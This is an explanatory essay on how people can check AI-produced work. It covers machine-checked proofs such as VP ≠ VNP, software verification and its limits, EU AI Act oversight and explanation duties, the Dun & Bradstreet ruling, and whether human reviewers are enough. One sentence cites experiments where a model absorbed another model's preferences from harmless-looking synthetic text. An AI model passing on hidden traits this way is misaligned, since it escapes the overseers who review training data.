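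In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, they are:

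determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, the full formula for either the determinant or the permanent contains about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut made of additions and multiplications.

People can be sure these arguments are valid without knowing how the models found them. But someone has to read the statement being proved and confirm that its definitions match what mathematicians mean by "permanent" and by a shortcut. If a definition accidentally allowed only calculations with ten steps, Lean would accept a correct proof of a much easier theorem. Lean's kernel can't check for this mistake, but a person can manage it because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

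### Proofs about software

Programs can have proofs too. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. According to the project behind Lean (2026), a tool then turns the program and the specification into "proof obligations", the statements that someone has to prove.

For example, this program removes the minus sign from a number:

if x < 0, return −x; otherwise, return x

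Suppose the specification requires that the result is never negative. The tool would produce two statements to prove: if x is below 0, then −x is at least 0, and if x is at least 0, then x is at least 0. Both are obviously true, so the program meets its specification for every possible x, whereas testing could have covered only some values.

The proof is correct but establishes less than it seems to. A program that always returns 0 would meet the same specification, because the engineer forgot to require that the number's size stay the same. The proof also treats x as an ordinary whole number, but a computer that stores whole numbers in eight bits can represent only those from −128 to 127. Removing the minus sign from −128 should give 128, which does not fit, and many processors return −128 instead.

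To catch the second problem, the proof must include a description of how the processor does arithmetic. Kraken is one such description, written in Lean, of the x64 processors used in most personal computers. Someone then has to check that Kraken matches the real chips. Lean's developers acknowledged in June 2026 that generating proof obligations in this way had not yet scaled well.

For decades the main obstacle to verifying code was the labour of writing the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a program that translates the C language into machine code, took about 3 person-years. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, says this labour is why companies rarely use verified code in their products.

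In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that single-threaded test programs built from one of these libraries, which is used with RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

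The proof does not show that the library calculates the right answers, or that it is safe when several sequences run at once. Within those limits, it is much stronger than any amount of testing. An engineer can read the limits in the statement of the result, while the limits of a test are harder to know because they depend on what the testers failed to think of.

### Correct work that nobody understands

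A proof can pass every check even if the people who publish it cannot explain it. The organisers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, write in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

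Under the experimental rules for 2027, authors and reviewers may use AI. Nobody may submit more than five papers, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video tests the author more than the proof, since a proof checker would find mistakes far better. A field also needs people who can teach a result, see where else it applies and notice when it answers the wrong question. A video is imperfect evidence of these abilities, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by a model.

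Most decisions are much harder to check than a theorem. No formal statement defines when a baby is well enough to go home, and the hospital may learn whether the decision was right only after the baby has left. People can still check parts of a decision, such as whether a cited guideline supports it or whether a drug dose is below a fixed maximum. A program could also block every tetracycline prescription for a child under 8, but it would be applying the same incomplete rule as MYCIN, and a similar check of Robodebt's arithmetic would have found no error.

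### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties on transparency and human oversight. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing credit or choosing job applicants, and safety components of products, such as lifts, that are already regulated by the European laws listed in Annex I.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table lists the current dates and two related laws.

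| Rule | What people must be able to understand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | What the system's output means and how to use it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, and its output | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 | A general-purpose model's abilities and limits, and broadly what it was trained on | 2 August 2025 |
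| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 in principle |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | How an automated decision used someone's personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| California's Assembly Bill 2013 | Broadly what a generative AI system was trained on | 1 January 2026 |

None of these laws expressly requires an interpretable model. Article 13, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for customers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". A supplier could therefore meet much of Article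 13 with good test results and clear instructions, even if the model is opaque.

Article 14 requires the supplier to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. Some of this requires understanding how the system behaves, but not how it computes. A nurse who knows that a sepsis model does badly on premature babies understands one of its limits, which testing can reveal. For most systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

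A high-risk system that is already on the market when these duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to nearly all the uses listed in Annex III. The amending law kept the article's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed until December 2027 the rule that makes listed systems high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

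### Explaining a €10 refusal

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a dispute about a mobile phone contract established what the explanation must contain. An Austrian operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet later told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

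In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data so that she could contest the decision. The court added that complex calculations did not excuse a company from this duty. Nor could a company meet it merely by handing over a complicated formula or a description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. By that standard, an equation like the newborn calculator's, given without comment, would probably not count as an explanation.

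The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can work this out without understanding its own model, by changing one fact in the application, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose an applicant scores 55 and needs 60, and three more years at the same address would have raised the score to 62. Telling the applicant this gives them accurate information they can use to object if the company has recorded the address wrongly.

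This substitute works less well when a decision depends on several facts together. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has moved recently or has never had a phone contract. An applicant to whom both apply would learn that changing either fact alone makes no difference, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. The company would have to test changes in pairs, and possibly in larger groups, to find this out.

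Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. This procedure deals with secrecy but does not make a large neural network easier to read.

### Publishing what went into a model

Disclosing training data requires even less understanding of the model. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain their models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

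The European Commission has issued a compulsory template for the summary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, developers must list the large public datasets they used and give the total amount of each type of data within broad ranges. They must also describe any private data, data from their own users and synthetic data. For text collected from the web, they must name the top 10% of domains. Smaller companies need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

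The Commission chose the level of detail partly to protect trade secrets, and one of the main purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A newspaper could learn that a developer had collected text from its website, but not which articles the developer used or whether any of them affected a particular answer. The entry on synthetic data could be more useful for safety than it looks, since the experiments with owls and numbers showed that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that appears harmless.

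California's Assembly Bill 2013 similarly requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, when they collected it, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. Both laws could fill some of the gaps reported in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

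### Is a human reviewer enough?

Human oversight requirements have attracted more criticism than the disclosure rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The experiments in which people missed most of a model's mistakes support his argument. Green also argued that the policies can do harm, because a government may adopt a poor system on the grounds that a person will check its output. That person then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

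Reviewing decisions properly is also expensive. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters would have taken 10,000 hours a week, the work of about 250 full-time staff. An organisation that buys an automated system to save money has an incentive to allow much less time, and a reviewer with one minute per case can do little more than approve the system's decision.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are objections to bad oversight. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a reviewer without the time or authority to disagree would hardly meet that standard. They can also point out that a person harmed by a decision benefits from having an official who can reverse it, even if that official would never have found the error alone.

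BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer organisations, makes a related case for Article 86, arguing that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know the reasons for it, so explanations must be good enough to support a challenge. An article published by the research programme AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption expressed more doubt about how much Article 86 would add to existing data protection law, but concluded that it could still be useful. The existing right in data protection law covers only fully automated decisions, while Article 86 can also apply when a person decides based on a system's output.

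Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove that oversight works. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their reviewers can do the job before using a system. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, although an organisation could plant errors and count how many they find. Airports already do this with X-ray machines that occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener notices it.
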